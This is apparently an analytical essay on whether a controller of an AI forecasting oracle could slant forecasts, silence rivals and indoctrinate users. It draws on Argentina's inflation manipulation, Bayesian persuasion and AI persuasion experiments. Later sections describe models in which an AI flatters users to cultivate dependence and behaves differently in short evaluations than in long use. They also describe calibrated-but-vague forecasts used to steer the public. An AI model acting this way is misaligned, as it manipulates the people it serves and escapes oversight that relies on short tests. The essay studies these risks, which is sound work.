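Open-weight models are a better reason to doubt that one company could keep a powerful oracle to itself. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy that the developer can't withdraw. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was eight points on the index, about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the lag at three months and seven points.

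The lag may be longer than this. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, compared results on public and private tests and found that public tests, which are easier for developers to train for, understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that also applied to Epoch AI's figure, the lag would be seven or eight months. Some of the difference may come from private testers running open models through outside services that make them perform worse. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at about seven months on one visual reasoning test, which asks about photographs of furniture assembly.

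Even eight months is a short time to hold an epistemic monopoly. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* found that the best open models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card were at most about a year behind the frontier. It concluded that a company would struggle to keep a market advantage without improving its models. However, none of these figures measures forecasting directly. A free copy of a model also doesn't include the private data, users' questions or reputation that might give an oracle an advantage.

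### What would let one predictor pull away

The leader would need to improve faster than its rivals for a long time, and AI that does AI research could make this possible. Suppose such a system lets the leader do ten years' worth of today's research in one year. If its rivals get the same speed-up, they can cover a four-month gap in about 12 days. If they don't, they will be more than nine years' worth of research behind by the end of the year. A lasting lead therefore depends mainly on whether the leader shares the system that does the research.

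Companies sometimes limit access to their best models. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities on its own. According to Epoch AI, selected partners were already using the model to find and fix bugs before its public release. In June, 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious vulnerabilities, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos. Giving the partners a head start made sense for defence, but it also shows how much a few organisations can do with a model before everyone else gets it. An oracle's controller could offer a similar head start to chosen banks or ministries.

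Withholding a model also stops others from training their own models on its answers, a method called distillation. Epoch AI has discussed whether distillation could help open-model companies keep up. But the controller can't use the model's answers to shape public opinion without publishing them, and publishing enough to win the public's trust gives rivals material to copy. It might reduce this risk by publishing forecasts without the reasoning behind them, which would give rivals less to learn from.

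A huge lead in AI might still produce only a small lead in forecasting, because much of politics and economics may be as unpredictable as a coin toss. Where forecasters are already close to the limit of what anyone could predict, a much more capable oracle would be only slightly more accurate. It could gain a larger lead on conditional and long-range questions, where current forecasters are weak or untested, but its accuracy on those questions would also be the hardest to verify.

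### Argentina's inflation figures

A state can attack rival sources even if its own figures are less accurate. From 2007 to 2015 the Argentine government manipulated its inflation statistics, and from 2011 it fined economists who published different ones. Inflation figures describe the past and aren't strictly forecasts, but Argentines relied on them to guess how fast prices would rise when they signed rental contracts, negotiated wages or decided how to save.

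*Learning from Potentially Biased Statistics* (Cavallo, Cruces and Perez-Truglia, 2016) reports that inflation in Argentina passed 10% in 2005, and that the following year the government pressed its statistics agency, INDEC, to change its methods in ways that would lower the figure. Early in 2007 the government fired Graciela Bevacqua, who ran the consumer price index. Official monthly inflation dropped from 1.1% in January to 0.4% in February. INDEC's own employees soon told the public what had happened.

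Rival inflation figures multiplied. Bevacqua joined a think tank that calculated inflation by INDEC's old method. A website launched in March 2008 used prices from online shops and showed inflation three times as high as the official rate. Some provinces kept publishing their own figures despite pressure from the central government. These sources used different data and methods but largely agreed that inflation was about ten percentage points a year higher than INDEC reported.

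In February 2011 Guillermo Moreno, the secretary of commerce, gave more than half a dozen consultancies 48 hours to explain their methods. INDEC itself reviewed the replies, according to GlobalCapital's *ARGENTINA*. The government then issued fines of 500,000 pesos (about $125,000) each. By July it had fined at least nine firms, according to MercoPress' *Argentina files criminal charges against consulting firm for publishing inflation data* (2011). One of them, Orlando J Ferreres & Asociados, had just received a second fine. In September a judge acting on a complaint by Moreno subpoenaed leading newspapers, the central bank and the local office of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) for information about the consultancies and their clients, according to MercoPress (2011).

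Argentina had no law against private inflation estimates, so the government issued fines for them under its Fair Trade Law, which forbids misleading descriptions of goods and services. It claimed that the estimates lacked "scientific rigour" and could confuse the public, according to Index on Censorship. Miguel Kiguel, an economist who was fined, told the organisation the aim was to scare professionals who put inflation above the official figure. Some of the fines were formally for withholding information. A court document published by Pensamiento Penal (2014) describes one such fine, from 11 March 2011, and the complaint that the officials responsible had abused their authority.

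Lower official inflation saved the government money on bonds whose payments rose with the index. The saving was smaller than it looked, because the government's own pension funds held most of these bonds. Investors recognised the manipulation, and the government had to pay much higher interest on new debt. Ferreres also suspected a political motive, since 2011 was an election year.

The fines stopped the consultancies from publishing their data directly for a while, though they kept collecting it. Opposition members of Congress, whom the government couldn't prosecute, then began publishing an average of the private estimates without naming the firms. The government also couldn't suppress the online price index, because an American company produced it. *The Economist* adopted that index in place of the official figure in 2012. In March 2013 the government reported annual inflation of 10.58%,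 while the opposition's figure was 24.43%, according to Quartz's *Argentines are now allowed to know the real rate of inflation*. An IMF official called the treatment of private estimates "censorship".

The courts eventually sided with the consultancies. By May 2013, four of the five panels of the federal appeals court for administrative law had quashed fines, according to the law firm Marval's *Federal Court of Appeals Quashes Fines on Consultancies for Private Inflation Estimates* (2013). The Supreme Court rejected the government's appeals in three of the cases that October. Marval represented one of the fined bodies, but its *The Supreme Court Denies Certiorari Review of Rulings That Revoked Fines* (2013) gives a detailed account of the legal reasoning. The judges held that the Fair Trade Law covers attempts to sell goods and services, and that a report on average prices is not an advertisement.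 Because this ground was narrow, the judgments left open whether a government could ban private estimates under a law written for the purpose.

### Did Argentines believe the official figures?

Cavallo and colleagues compared the official and unofficial rates with a monthly national survey that asked households how much inflation they expected over the next year. After the manipulation began, these expectations quickly moved away from the official rate and towards the unofficial ones.

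To find out how people used the official figures, the researchers ran an experiment in December 2012 with 3,138 people from an online opinion survey. Most participants read a sentence saying that annual inflation was about 10%, 20% or 30%, according to either an official or an unofficial indicator. Each version was true of some real indicator. For example, the official measure of consumer prices had risen by about 10%, while another official price measure had risen by about 20%. Participants then estimated inflation over the past year.

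| Inflation rate in the message | Average belief when the source was official | Average belief when the source was unofficial |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.6% | 26.4% |
| 20% | 33.6% | 28.9% |
| 30% | 42.1% | 34.8% |

People who read no message gave an average of 28.3%, so an official figure of 10% barely changed beliefs. Higher official figures did lead to higher beliefs, so people weren't ignoring them. They seem to have mentally added about ten points to official figures, since an official 10% had nearly the same effect as an unofficial 20%, and an official 20% nearly the same effect as an unofficial 30%.

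The researchers describe this with a model in which people average three things: their earlier belief π₀, the unofficial figure u, and the official figure o corrected for the bias b₀ that they think it has. The new belief is

π₁ = (1 − w₁ − w₂)π₀ + w₁u + w₂(o − b₀),

where the weights w₁ and w₂ depend on how precise people think each source is. Someone who thinks that the government understates inflation by ten points has b₀ = −10, and so treats an official 10% as 20%.

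People also have to learn what the bias is. In the model, they compare the official figure with the unofficial one and with what they already believed, and they learn more slowly if they think either source is imprecise. The government's claim that its rivals lacked rigour may therefore have been useful even if nobody concluded that the official figure was right, because people who doubted the private estimates would take longer to work out how wrong that figure was.

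The participants were not typical Argentines. About 61% had completed higher education, compared with 16% of the population, and only 24% said they had voted for the president, compared with 54%. The results were similar after the researchers adjusted for such differences. They also warn that only about half of the response in similar experiments reflected real learning, because people may repeat a number they have just read.

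Argentina is good evidence that people can recognise and correct for biased figures, but the circumstances there made it easier. The bias had stayed near ten points for almost six years, the newspapers discussed it constantly, and several rival figures agreed with each other. If an oracle's controller slanted only a few forecasts, people would have no constant bias to subtract, and if the oracle had no rivals, they would have nothing to compare those forecasts with.

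Ordinary experience alone might not have shown people how prices were changing. In 2013 the government froze the prices of many supermarket products. The researchers questioned shoppers outside a large supermarket and found they hadn't noticed that the controlled prices had risen much less than the others. People who can't tell which groceries have gone up more in price would have even more trouble checking a forecast of war.

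The manipulation may also have damaged trust in honest figures. In the experiment, raising an unofficial figure from 20% to 30% changed beliefs about twice as much as raising it from 10% to 20%, though the difference was only borderline significant (p = 0.072). Between December 2012 and July 2013, unofficial inflation fell by five points while households' expectations rose by one. Cavallo and colleagues suggest that people had learned to suspect any low figure, whoever published it, but they have no comparable data from before 2007 to test this. In December 2015 a new government, whose head of statistics compared INDEC to "scorched earth", stopped publishing the official index.

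### The case for one official voice

Unlike Argentina's government, some authorities can have a good reason for silencing other sources. Suppose a cyclone is heading for a city with two roads out. The weather service tells the northern districts to take one road and the southern districts to take the other. A popular oracle then predicts that the storm will land 40 kilometres further up the coast. Some people take the wrong road, and others wait to see which forecast is right. Even if the oracle's forecast is slightly better, more people may die with two conflicting plans than with either one alone.

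Having many forecasters also makes false alarms more likely. If ten independent forecasters each have a 5% chance of wrongly announcing a disaster in a given season, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. After several false alarms, people may ignore a correct warning. Some forecasters also gain from raising alarms. Someone who predicts an earthquake every month will eventually be right and can advertise the success, whereas an official agency has to answer for both its false alarms and the disasters it missed. Punishing a reckless forecaster afterwards doesn't help people who died on a blocked road, so a government has a legitimate case for preventing conflicting warnings.

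This argument is strong when people have to act together within hours, so it supports giving one body the authority to order an evacuation. It is a much weaker argument for banning other forecasts a week before the storm, or criticism of the official forecast a week after it. Such a ban would also lead to deaths. If the official service misses one disaster in ten, and independent forecasters would have caught half of those, then silencing them removes the only warning in one disaster out of twenty. An official service may also delay a warning for bad reasons, for example because a minister doesn't want to evacuate a city just before an election.

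The effect on bank runs is harder to judge, because a single trusted forecaster can calm depositors when a false rumour spreads but can also start a run by itself. An official monopoly on forecasts of bank failure would therefore protect the banks only as long as the forecaster was honest.

The Argentine government complained that private estimates created uncertainty and confusion. According to Marval, Enrique Petracchi, one of the judges in the cases, replied that the government hadn't explained how this confusion would affect people's purchases of any particular goods or services. He was interpreting a consumer law, but his reply suggests a way to tell good reasons from bad ones for any ban on rival forecasts. A government that wants a single forecast should be able to name the joint action that disagreement would disrupt. In the cyclone, that action is the evacuation. Households that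 disagree about inflation don't disrupt a joint action, and a government that called a recession or a close election an emergency would also have difficulty naming one.

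## What would count as indoctrination by a predictor

If a controller silenced its rivals, its users might rely on its forecasts only because they had no other source, and would drop them as soon as a better one appeared. Such users would not have been indoctrinated. Premise 5 of the argument is that sustained slanting produces lasting beliefs. Testing it requires a definition of indoctrination that separates people who have no alternative to an oracle from people who can no longer doubt it.

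### Four accounts of indoctrination

Philosophers of education have long tried to distinguish indoctrination from teaching by the teacher's intention, the content, the method or the result.

In a well-known account, the philosopher Ivan Snook says that a teacher indoctrinates by trying to make pupils believe something regardless of the evidence. This leaves out the teacher who passes on a dogma she absorbed as a child and thinks she is only explaining the facts. *Another Look at Indoctrination* argues that intention isn't necessary, and that the debate has neglected what the learner experiences. An encyclopedia definition by Huttunen also allows for indoctrination without an indoctrinator, since it covers unethical influence that comes from the content or the institution. This matters for an oracle, whose slant could come from training data that nobody chose with a particular belief in mind.

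The content account, described in *Indoctrination* (Ranalli, 2022), defines indoctrination as teaching an ideology. But ordinary civics lessons promote liberal democracy, and most people wouldn't call them indoctrination. Counting only false or unjustified ideologies doesn't help much, because reasonable people disagree about which ones those are. The account also fits a predictor badly, because a single forecast, such as a 5% chance that a bank will fail, isn't part of any ideology, although a thousand slanted forecasts about the economy might add up to one.

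On the method account, indoctrination bypasses reason, for example by punishing pupils who ask questions. Ranalli raises two problems with this account. Skilled indoctrinators often teach arguments for their doctrine and rebuttals to its critics, so their pupils can reason about it fluently. And teachers sometimes have to bypass reason, because pupils must accept some principles of reasoning before they can evaluate anything. *The Limits of Indoctrination Talk* (Blog of the APA, 2026) makes a similar point about classroom decorations. Pupils need open-minded judgement to weigh a poster's message, but they develop that judgement at school, and bare walls would influence them too. Most adults who consult an oracle already have some independent judgement, but children who grew up with the oracle might not.

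Ranalli favours an outcome account, on which indoctrination produces dogmatism, the habit of ignoring or dismissing relevant challenges to a belief. He gives the example of ISIS instructors who teach recruits to disregard every alternative to the group's version of Islam. Awkwardly for this account, people can also be dogmatic about the truth. A pupil may be certain that the Earth is round without having heard a flat-earther's arguments, which seems harmless.

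The outcome account suits a predictor best, because investigators can apply it without knowing what the controller intended or deciding what counts as an ideology. On this account, indoctrination means causing people to hold beliefs in a way that resists later contrary evidence. Suppose a user thinks there is a 60% chance of war (odds of 3 to 2), then sees evidence that is four times as likely if there will be no war. By Bayes' rule, the user's estimate should fall to about 27% (odds of 3 to 8), so a user who only drops to 58% is resisting the evidence.

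People who barely change their minds aren't always dogmatic. Someone who has seen an oracle forecast well ten thousand times should lose little confidence in it after one bad week. Investigators would have to compare how much people change their minds with how much the evidence warrants.

The round-Earth objection is also weaker here, because dogmatism about the Earth's shape is limited to one claim that will stay true. Someone who trusts an oracle dogmatically will believe whatever its controller publishes next, which is dangerous even if every answer so far has been correct.

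Some kinds of influence are too weak to meet this definition. An oracle informs people if it gives them evidence and they change their beliefs about as much as the evidence warrants. It persuades them if the controller picks the answer to produce a particular belief or action, whether or not the answer is true. Propaganda is sustained persuasion of a whole population, and it can work even on people who privately doubt it, as long as they think everyone else believes it. Argentina's inflation figures were arguably propaganda, but households that mentally corrected them were not indoctrinated.

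### Three oracles

The four accounts give different verdicts on three imaginary oracles.

| Oracle | Intention | Content | Method | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, and obeyed without understanding | No | No | Arguably | Only if people would keep obeying after it failed |
| Slanted on one question | Probably not | No | Arguably | Only if the belief would survive exposure of the slant |
| Teaches distrust of all rivals | Usually | Possibly | Not if it gives arguments | Yes, if the distrust resists evidence |

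The correct oracle looks suspicious on the method account, because people accept its answers without weighing any reasons. In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) call a similar condition "epistemia", the feeling of knowing something without having done the work of judging it. They point out that a search engine returns several documents for the user to compare, while a chatbot returns one fluent answer. They argue for this idea but don't measure it. Their claim that language models track patterns in text and not truth is hard to reconcile with models that successfully forecast events nobody has written about yet. The worry about users doesn't depend on that claim, because a user can wrongly feel that she understands a correct forecast.

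On the outcome account, whether people have been indoctrinated depends on what they would do if the oracle began to fail. For example, events it gives an 80% chance might start happening only half the time. People who then turn to another source were merely relying on the oracle, as they might rely on a map, while people who explain away every miss hold their trust dogmatically, even though the oracle was honest until then. An observer might be unable to tell the two groups apart before the failure.

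The arms manufacturer's oracle, which reported a 60% chance of war within ten years instead of the original 20%, is slanted on one question. Its controller is deceiving the public but not yet indoctrinating them. If a whistleblower published the original forecast, most people might well go back to it. If nobody did, the false belief could last ten years just because no contrary evidence reached anyone.

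So a belief can last because people resist evidence or because they never see any. Premise 5 requires only lasting beliefs, which a monopoly could produce without making anyone dogmatic. The distinction matters mainly for the remedy, since an independent forecast might quickly correct people who had lacked evidence but would do little for those who had learned to dismiss it.

Teaching users to distrust an oracle's rivals is the clearest case of indoctrination, and it can work even on people who reason correctly. Suppose a user is 90% confident that the oracle is honest, and believes that rivals sharply contradict an honest oracle on 10% of questions and a slanted one on 60%. When a rival sharply contradicts the oracle, her confidence that it is honest falls to 60%.

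If the oracle persuades her that a hostile power runs the rivals and has them attack honest forecasts 80% of the time, the same contradiction raises her odds to 12 to 1, or about 92%. She applies Bayes' rule correctly both times, but the contradiction that should have warned her now increases her trust.

Warnings about rivals can be accurate and informative, such as an oracle's warning to ignore astrologers. The resulting distrust is dogmatic if people would keep it even after seeing that the rivals had forecast well.

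### Steering people with calibrated forecasts

A controller may be able to influence decisions without indoctrinating anyone or publishing a false probability. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who chooses how to investigate each case but must report the full result to a judge. The judge knows that only 30% of defendants are guilty, and convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50%. By choosing the right investigation, the prosecutor can get 60% of defendants convicted, even if the judge knows how the investigation was designed.

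The same method works for an oracle. Suppose 30% of a government's proposed policies would work, and the public supports any policy it thinks has at least a 50% chance of working. The oracle can tell which policies would work, and its controller wants as much support as possible. If the controller publishes nothing, the public gives every policy a 30% chance and supports none. If the controller publishes all the oracle's predictions, the public supports the 30% that would work.

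The controller can do better by being vague. If 30 out of 100 policies would work, it publishes "50%" for those 30 and for 30 of the 70 that would fail, chosen at random. It publishes "0%" for the other 40.

| Published forecast | Policies that would work | Policies that would fail | Share that would work | Does the public support them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 | 30 | 50% | Yes |
| 0% | 0 | 40 | 0% | No |

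Every forecast is calibrated, yet the share of policies with support has risen from 0% to 60%. The controller always says "50%" when a policy would work. When a policy would fail, the controller says "50%" with probability 3/7 and "0%" with probability 4/7.

No calibrated rule can produce more support than this. If the forecasts are calibrated, their average equals the share of policies that work, which is 30%. Let s be the share of policies with a forecast of at least 50%. Those policies alone contribute at least 0.5s to the average, so 0.5s can't exceed 0.3, and s can't exceed 0.6.

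The published forecasts would even look skilful. Their average Brier score would be 0.15 (0.25 on 60% of the policies and 0 on the rest), which is better than the 0.21 someone would get by forecasting 30% every time. Publishing all of the oracle's information would give a score of 0, but the public has no way of knowing that such a score was possible.

If a policy that works helps the public as much as a failed one harms it, the 30 successes and 30 failures cancel out, and the public is no better off than if it had supported nothing. All the benefit of the oracle's knowledge goes to the controller. But nobody has been irrational, because a person who hears only "50%" is right to believe 50%. The controller slanted these answers by making them vaguer to serve itself, but they don't indoctrinate anyone.

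The method depends on the public supporting a policy only when its probability of success passes some threshold. Bad news about a policy then doesn't hurt the controller, because the public would have rejected that policy anyway. If support instead rose in proportion to the probability of success, average support would be the same whatever the controller revealed. The controller can therefore gain more when people face all-or-nothing choices, such as how to vote or whether to withdraw their savings, than when they can adjust a little at a time.

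The controller must also commit to the rule in advance. Once the oracle predicts that a policy would fail, the controller is tempted to publish "50%" anyway. If it did this for all 70 failures, only 30% of the policies with a "50%" forecast would work, and a public that expected this would support none of them. Kamenica and Gentzkow give several examples of commitment in practice, such as schools adopting coarse grading scales and medical researchers registering a trial's design before it starts. The economists also show that a sender who can't commit never gains more than one who can, so the 60% is an upper limit.

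An oracle's controller could commit itself by publishing a fixed rule for how coarsely it reports probabilities. Regular calibration checks might also commit it, since a controller that overused "50%" would eventually fail them. The checks would then give people a good reason to believe forecasts that the controller had designed to steer them.

### When rivals make a controller reveal more

A second oracle can undo this steering if its controller wants the opposite result. Suppose an opposition party has an equally good oracle and wants the public to reject every policy. The party can't remove information the first controller has published, but it can publish more.

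For the 60 policies with a "50%" forecast, the opposition could reveal that one or two would definitely work. The rest would then have a chance of about 49%, and the public would support almost none of the 60. The first controller would respond by identifying some of the rest as certain failures, which would bring the others back up to 50%. As long as the public is uncertain about any policy, one of the two controllers gains by revealing more, so they have no reason to stop until the public knows which policies would work and supports exactly those 30.

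This holds only if both controllers can reveal anything that either of them knows and their interests are opposed. If two companies both want the public to support the policies, the second has no reason to add anything to the first one's forecasts. So a country with five oracles could be as badly informed as a country with one, if all five owners wanted the same thing. Under other assumptions about what controllers know and can communicate, competition can reduce the information people receive.

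In *Competition in Persuasion*, Wu and Ye tested the idea in an experiment. With one sender, the results strongly supported Kamenica and Gentzkow's theory. The sender used a deliberately noisy signal, and the receiver followed it. When two competing senders revealed information publicly, one after the other, they revealed more in total than the single sender had, and the first used the noisy signal less.

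People might benefit from competition between sources even if they consult only one. *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (2020) analyses several sources that each commit to a rule for what they will reveal before a person chooses one of them. If the sources are even slightly unsure of each other's preferences, the person gets the entire benefit of the information. But this protects only people who can tell how much each rule would reveal before they choose, and users of an oracle would rarely know what it had left out.

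### When is it reasonable to defer?

Deference means adopting a source's answer in place of one's own judgement. It isn't a sign of indoctrination, and people couldn't manage without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Education* (2025) explains that Descartes and Locke wanted each person to examine the basis of their own ideas, and that they badly underestimated how much everyone depends on other people's knowledge. Many philosophers now think a person can be intellectually autonomous while relying heavily on experts. On one such view, people take responsibility for their beliefs by thinking carefully about which sources to trust.

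Philosophers disagree about whether an authority's judgement should replace a person's own reasons. Linda Zagzebski and others hold that it should, a position called preemptionism. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) examines what this would mean for AI systems that are more reliable than their users.

The main argument for preemptionism is based on track records. Suppose an oracle is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions and a user is right on 60%, and their mistakes are unrelated. They disagree on 42% of questions, and in those cases the oracle is right about 86% of the time. A user who always follows the oracle is right 90% of the time, while one who overrules it in a random half of their disagreements is right 75% of the time.

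That is a strong case for following the oracle's answer, but a weaker one for discarding one's own reasons. The oracle is right about 93% of the time when the user agrees with it and about 86% of the time when she disagrees. A user who had discarded her own view would be 90% confident in both cases. Suppose she would evacuate only if she was at least 90% sure of a flood. If the oracle predicted a flood and she had discarded her own judgement that none was coming, she would evacuate even though the chance of a flood was only about 86%.

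Lange prefers this alternative, the total evidence view, on which the AI's answer carries great weight but joins the user's own reasons. He lists four situations in which the user should withhold deference or reconsider it:

- The question lies outside the area in which the AI has proved reliable.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or repeated errors.
- A human or AI source of comparable reliability disagrees.
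- The user has reasons that the AI plausibly didn't consider.

Otherwise the user defers, so in practice the two views will often recommend the same thing. They differ in what users keep in mind. Lange worries that people will assume a successful AI has already taken their reasons into account. A local engineer who knows that a floodgate is broken, for instance, might say nothing because she assumes the oracle's prediction already accounts for it. Lange also argues that users who keep weighing their own reasons will keep their expertise. This is plausible, but he offers no data on whether it happens.

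A monopolist could make Lange's conditions much less useful, because users would have no comparable source that could disagree with the oracle and would find it hard to get evidence of bias. Under the first condition, they would still have reason to be cautious about the oracle's answers to long-range questions, where it has no track record yet.

Another advantage of AI authorities, according to Lange, is that they operate without social or economic pressures. An oracle's controller does face such pressures, so users would also need to judge whether the controller is honest. The 90% figure in the track-record argument applies only as long as the controller is honest.

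### How reliance can grow

Reasonable deference might turn into habit. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, gives the example of someone who asks an assistant for driving directions. The assistant is usually right, so the person stops checking. A year later they follow every turn and couldn't work out the route alone, although they still want to go to the same places.

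In Oberman's model, ε is the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. It changes from one round of advice to the next according to

εₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ)εₜ + η(1 − εₜ).

Here δ is the share of existing reliance that fades each round, and η measures how strongly the latest message builds reliance. The factor 1 − ε makes growth slow as less independent behaviour remains. With η = 0.01 and no fading, reliance rises from zero to about 10% after ten rounds and 63% after a hundred. If reliance fades and the oracle keeps sending such messages, ε settles at η/(η + δ).

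The oracle's reward is the user's approval. In each round it can give the most helpful answer, or it can cultivate reliance with a more flattering or engaging message that is slightly less useful. Cultivating reliance lowers immediate approval by c. But reliant users second-guess the oracle less and rate it higher, so approval rises by α for each unit of reliance. The oracle values approval one round later at a fraction γ of approval now, and a patient oracle has a γ close to 1.

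Starting from zero reliance, one cultivating message adds η to reliance. With no fading, this brings in an extra αη of approval in every later round, worth αηγ/(1 − γ) in total. Cultivation pays if that is more than c. Allowing for fading, the threshold is

γ* = c / (αη + c(1 − δ)).

An oracle with γ at or below γ* always gives the helpful answer. In Oberman's example, α = 1, c = 0.1, η = 0.01 and δ = 0, so γ* is about 0.909. An oracle with γ = 0.95 is therefore patient enough to cultivate the person's reliance. Each message benefits the oracle less as reliance grows, and the oracle stops after 64 messages, when about 47% of the person's behaviour follows its advice.

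The result changes if the relationship is short. Suppose reliance returns to zero at the end of each session. In a session of 15 rounds, a cultivating message in the first round can pay off in the remaining 14. The extra approval is worth

0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95¹⁴) ≈ 0.097,

which is less than the cost of 0.1, so the oracle never cultivates. A sixteenth round raises the value to about 0.102, and now it does. The oracle's reward is the same in both cases, so a test of its behaviour in short sessions might reveal nothing about what it would do over a longer relationship. A company that earns its money from subscriptions might make the same calculation on its oracle's behalf.

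The model also applies to the correct oracle that everyone obeys. If an oracle always recommends what a person would have done anyway, the person loses nothing at first. But as ε rises, the oracle could redirect a larger share of the person's behaviour, and the person has less power to prevent it. Oberman writes, "Kindness does not restore the guarantee", because the person couldn't resist if the oracle stopped being kind.

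These are mathematical results about an invented user, and Oberman states many of their limits. The model uses a single number for all reliance, although a person might trust an oracle about traffic and ignore it about politics. It has only one oracle, so the user can't switch to another. It also leaves out users who interpret the advice and make their own plan, such as a driver who guesses from a recommended turn that there is traffic ahead and takes a third road. It omits the gradual loss of unused skills, which would make matters worse.

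The most important assumption for indoctrination is that reliance never depends on the quality of the advice. Oberman chose this deliberately to study the worst case, but it means that users in the model would keep following an oracle whose advice had become terrible. Because the model assumes that users don't respond to evidence, it can't show how real people would come to behave that way.

Oberman's model is also about compliance, and it holds the person's goals fixed. It describes a driver who can no longer choose the route. Oberman leaves the case where the advice persuades the driver to want a different destination for future work.

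## Evidence that AI answers change beliefs and that owners adjust them

Oberman's model leaves open whether an AI's advice can change what people believe as well as what they do. Experiments suggest that it can, at least temporarily. In most of them, people discuss a political question with a chatbot and rate their opinion before and after. This differs from reading an oracle's forecast, but there is much less research on how people respond to AI forecasts.

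### What makes a chatbot persuasive

For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, then discussed it with one of 19 language models told to argue for one side. A control group had no persuasive conversation. Opinions moved by 8.3 points on average when the researchers told the models only to be as persuasive as they could, and by 10.6 points when they told the models to concentrate on facts and evidence.

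Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than one point. Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in computing power. But two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, differed by 3.5 points even though they were probably the same size, because OpenAI had trained them differently after the initial training on text.

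The researchers produced a similar gain themselves by training a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change a person's mind most, then sending that reply. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about six points to nine, roughly level with the August version of GPT-4o. So neither an oracle's controller nor its critics would need the largest model or a file on every user to argue effectively for or against a slanted forecast.

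The more persuasive models were often less accurate. Of the 466,769 factual claims that the researchers checked, 81% were mostly accurate. But when they told the March version of GPT-4o to rely on facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions moved opinions by an estimated 15.9 points, and about 30% of their claims were inaccurate. False claims don't seem to be what made the models persuasive, because telling one model to invent facts made it less accurate without making it more persuasive. Perhaps a model that has to produce many facts runs out of accurate ones.

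Some participants read only a 200-word message, and their opinions moved about two-thirds as much as those of people who talked to the same model. People who read a published forecast don't have a conversation either, so a controller might get much of the effect by publishing a short explanation next to each forecast. But the message contained arguments, so we can't tell from this result how much a bare "60%" would move anyone.

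### Chatbots against trained persuaders

A controller could also hire people to argue for its forecasts, as governments and companies have long done. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included world champion debaters, who had chosen the topics and were paid to prepare for about eight hours. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

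| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters still lost to the AI after the coaching, which let them practise against it and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. However, its lead disappeared when the researchers limited it to human writing speed and message length. Without those limits, the AI wrote 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters before coaching. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without the limits and about 12 with them. Its advantage therefore seems to come from how much material it can produce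 on demand.

In a separate experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average donation by 21 pence, while canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased it by 7 pence. The persuasion affected what participants did, although only small sums were involved.

Premise 3 is that the public can't tell slanted answers from honest ones. The most worrying evidence for it is that the share of inaccurate claims in a conversation had a correlation of only 0.05 with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Participants also felt they had learned as much from the inaccurate claims as from the accurate ones. Later events can count against a false forecast, but they may never expose the false arguments that came with it.

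### How long the effects last

Hackenburg and colleagues found that between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month after the 2025 conversations. In September 2026 the second team surveyed its participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

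If 60% of the remaining shift in opinion faded every month, only about 1% would be left after five months. The AI's 14% is well above that, which suggests that opinions fall back quickly and then level off. The comparison is rough because the two projects used different models and participants.

A controller could sustain a shift in opinion by repeating the message. Suppose each conversation moves someone 10 points, 60% of the total shift fades every month, and each new conversation adds a full 10 points to what remains. With one conversation a month, the shift would eventually range from 6.7 points just before each conversation to 16.7 points just after it. If the conversations stopped, the shift would fall to about one point within three months of the last one.

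That would be serious influence, but it would depend on the controller continuing to slant the answers, while Premise 5 requires beliefs that last. It's also unclear whether the effects of repeated conversations add up this way. People might get bored, or remember an argument better each time they hear it. Hackenburg and colleagues list this as a question for future research.

### Assistants with a hidden slant

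In these experiments the chatbot argued openly for a position. An oracle's controller would presumably want people to think its answers were neutral. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, tested the effect of hidden bias on 299 Americans, split about evenly between Democrats and Republicans. Each participant used a version of GPT-3.5 that hidden instructions had made liberal, conservative or neutral.

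Participants first used the assistant to learn about obscure political topics, such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end. They treated it much like a search engine, and 81% of opening questions just asked what the topic was. On topics that liberals usually support, the conservative assistant moved members of both parties to the right. Compared with the neutral assistant, it multiplied the odds of a more conservative shift by about four (the estimated coefficients were 1.44 for Democrats and 1.42 for Republicans, and e^1.44 ≈ 4.2).

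The slant didn't always matter. The liberal assistant didn't increase support for the same topics more than the neutral one did, apparently because the neutral one had already moved people to the left. Republicans who used the conservative assistant on conservative topics also showed no significant extra shift, perhaps because they agreed with it from the start.

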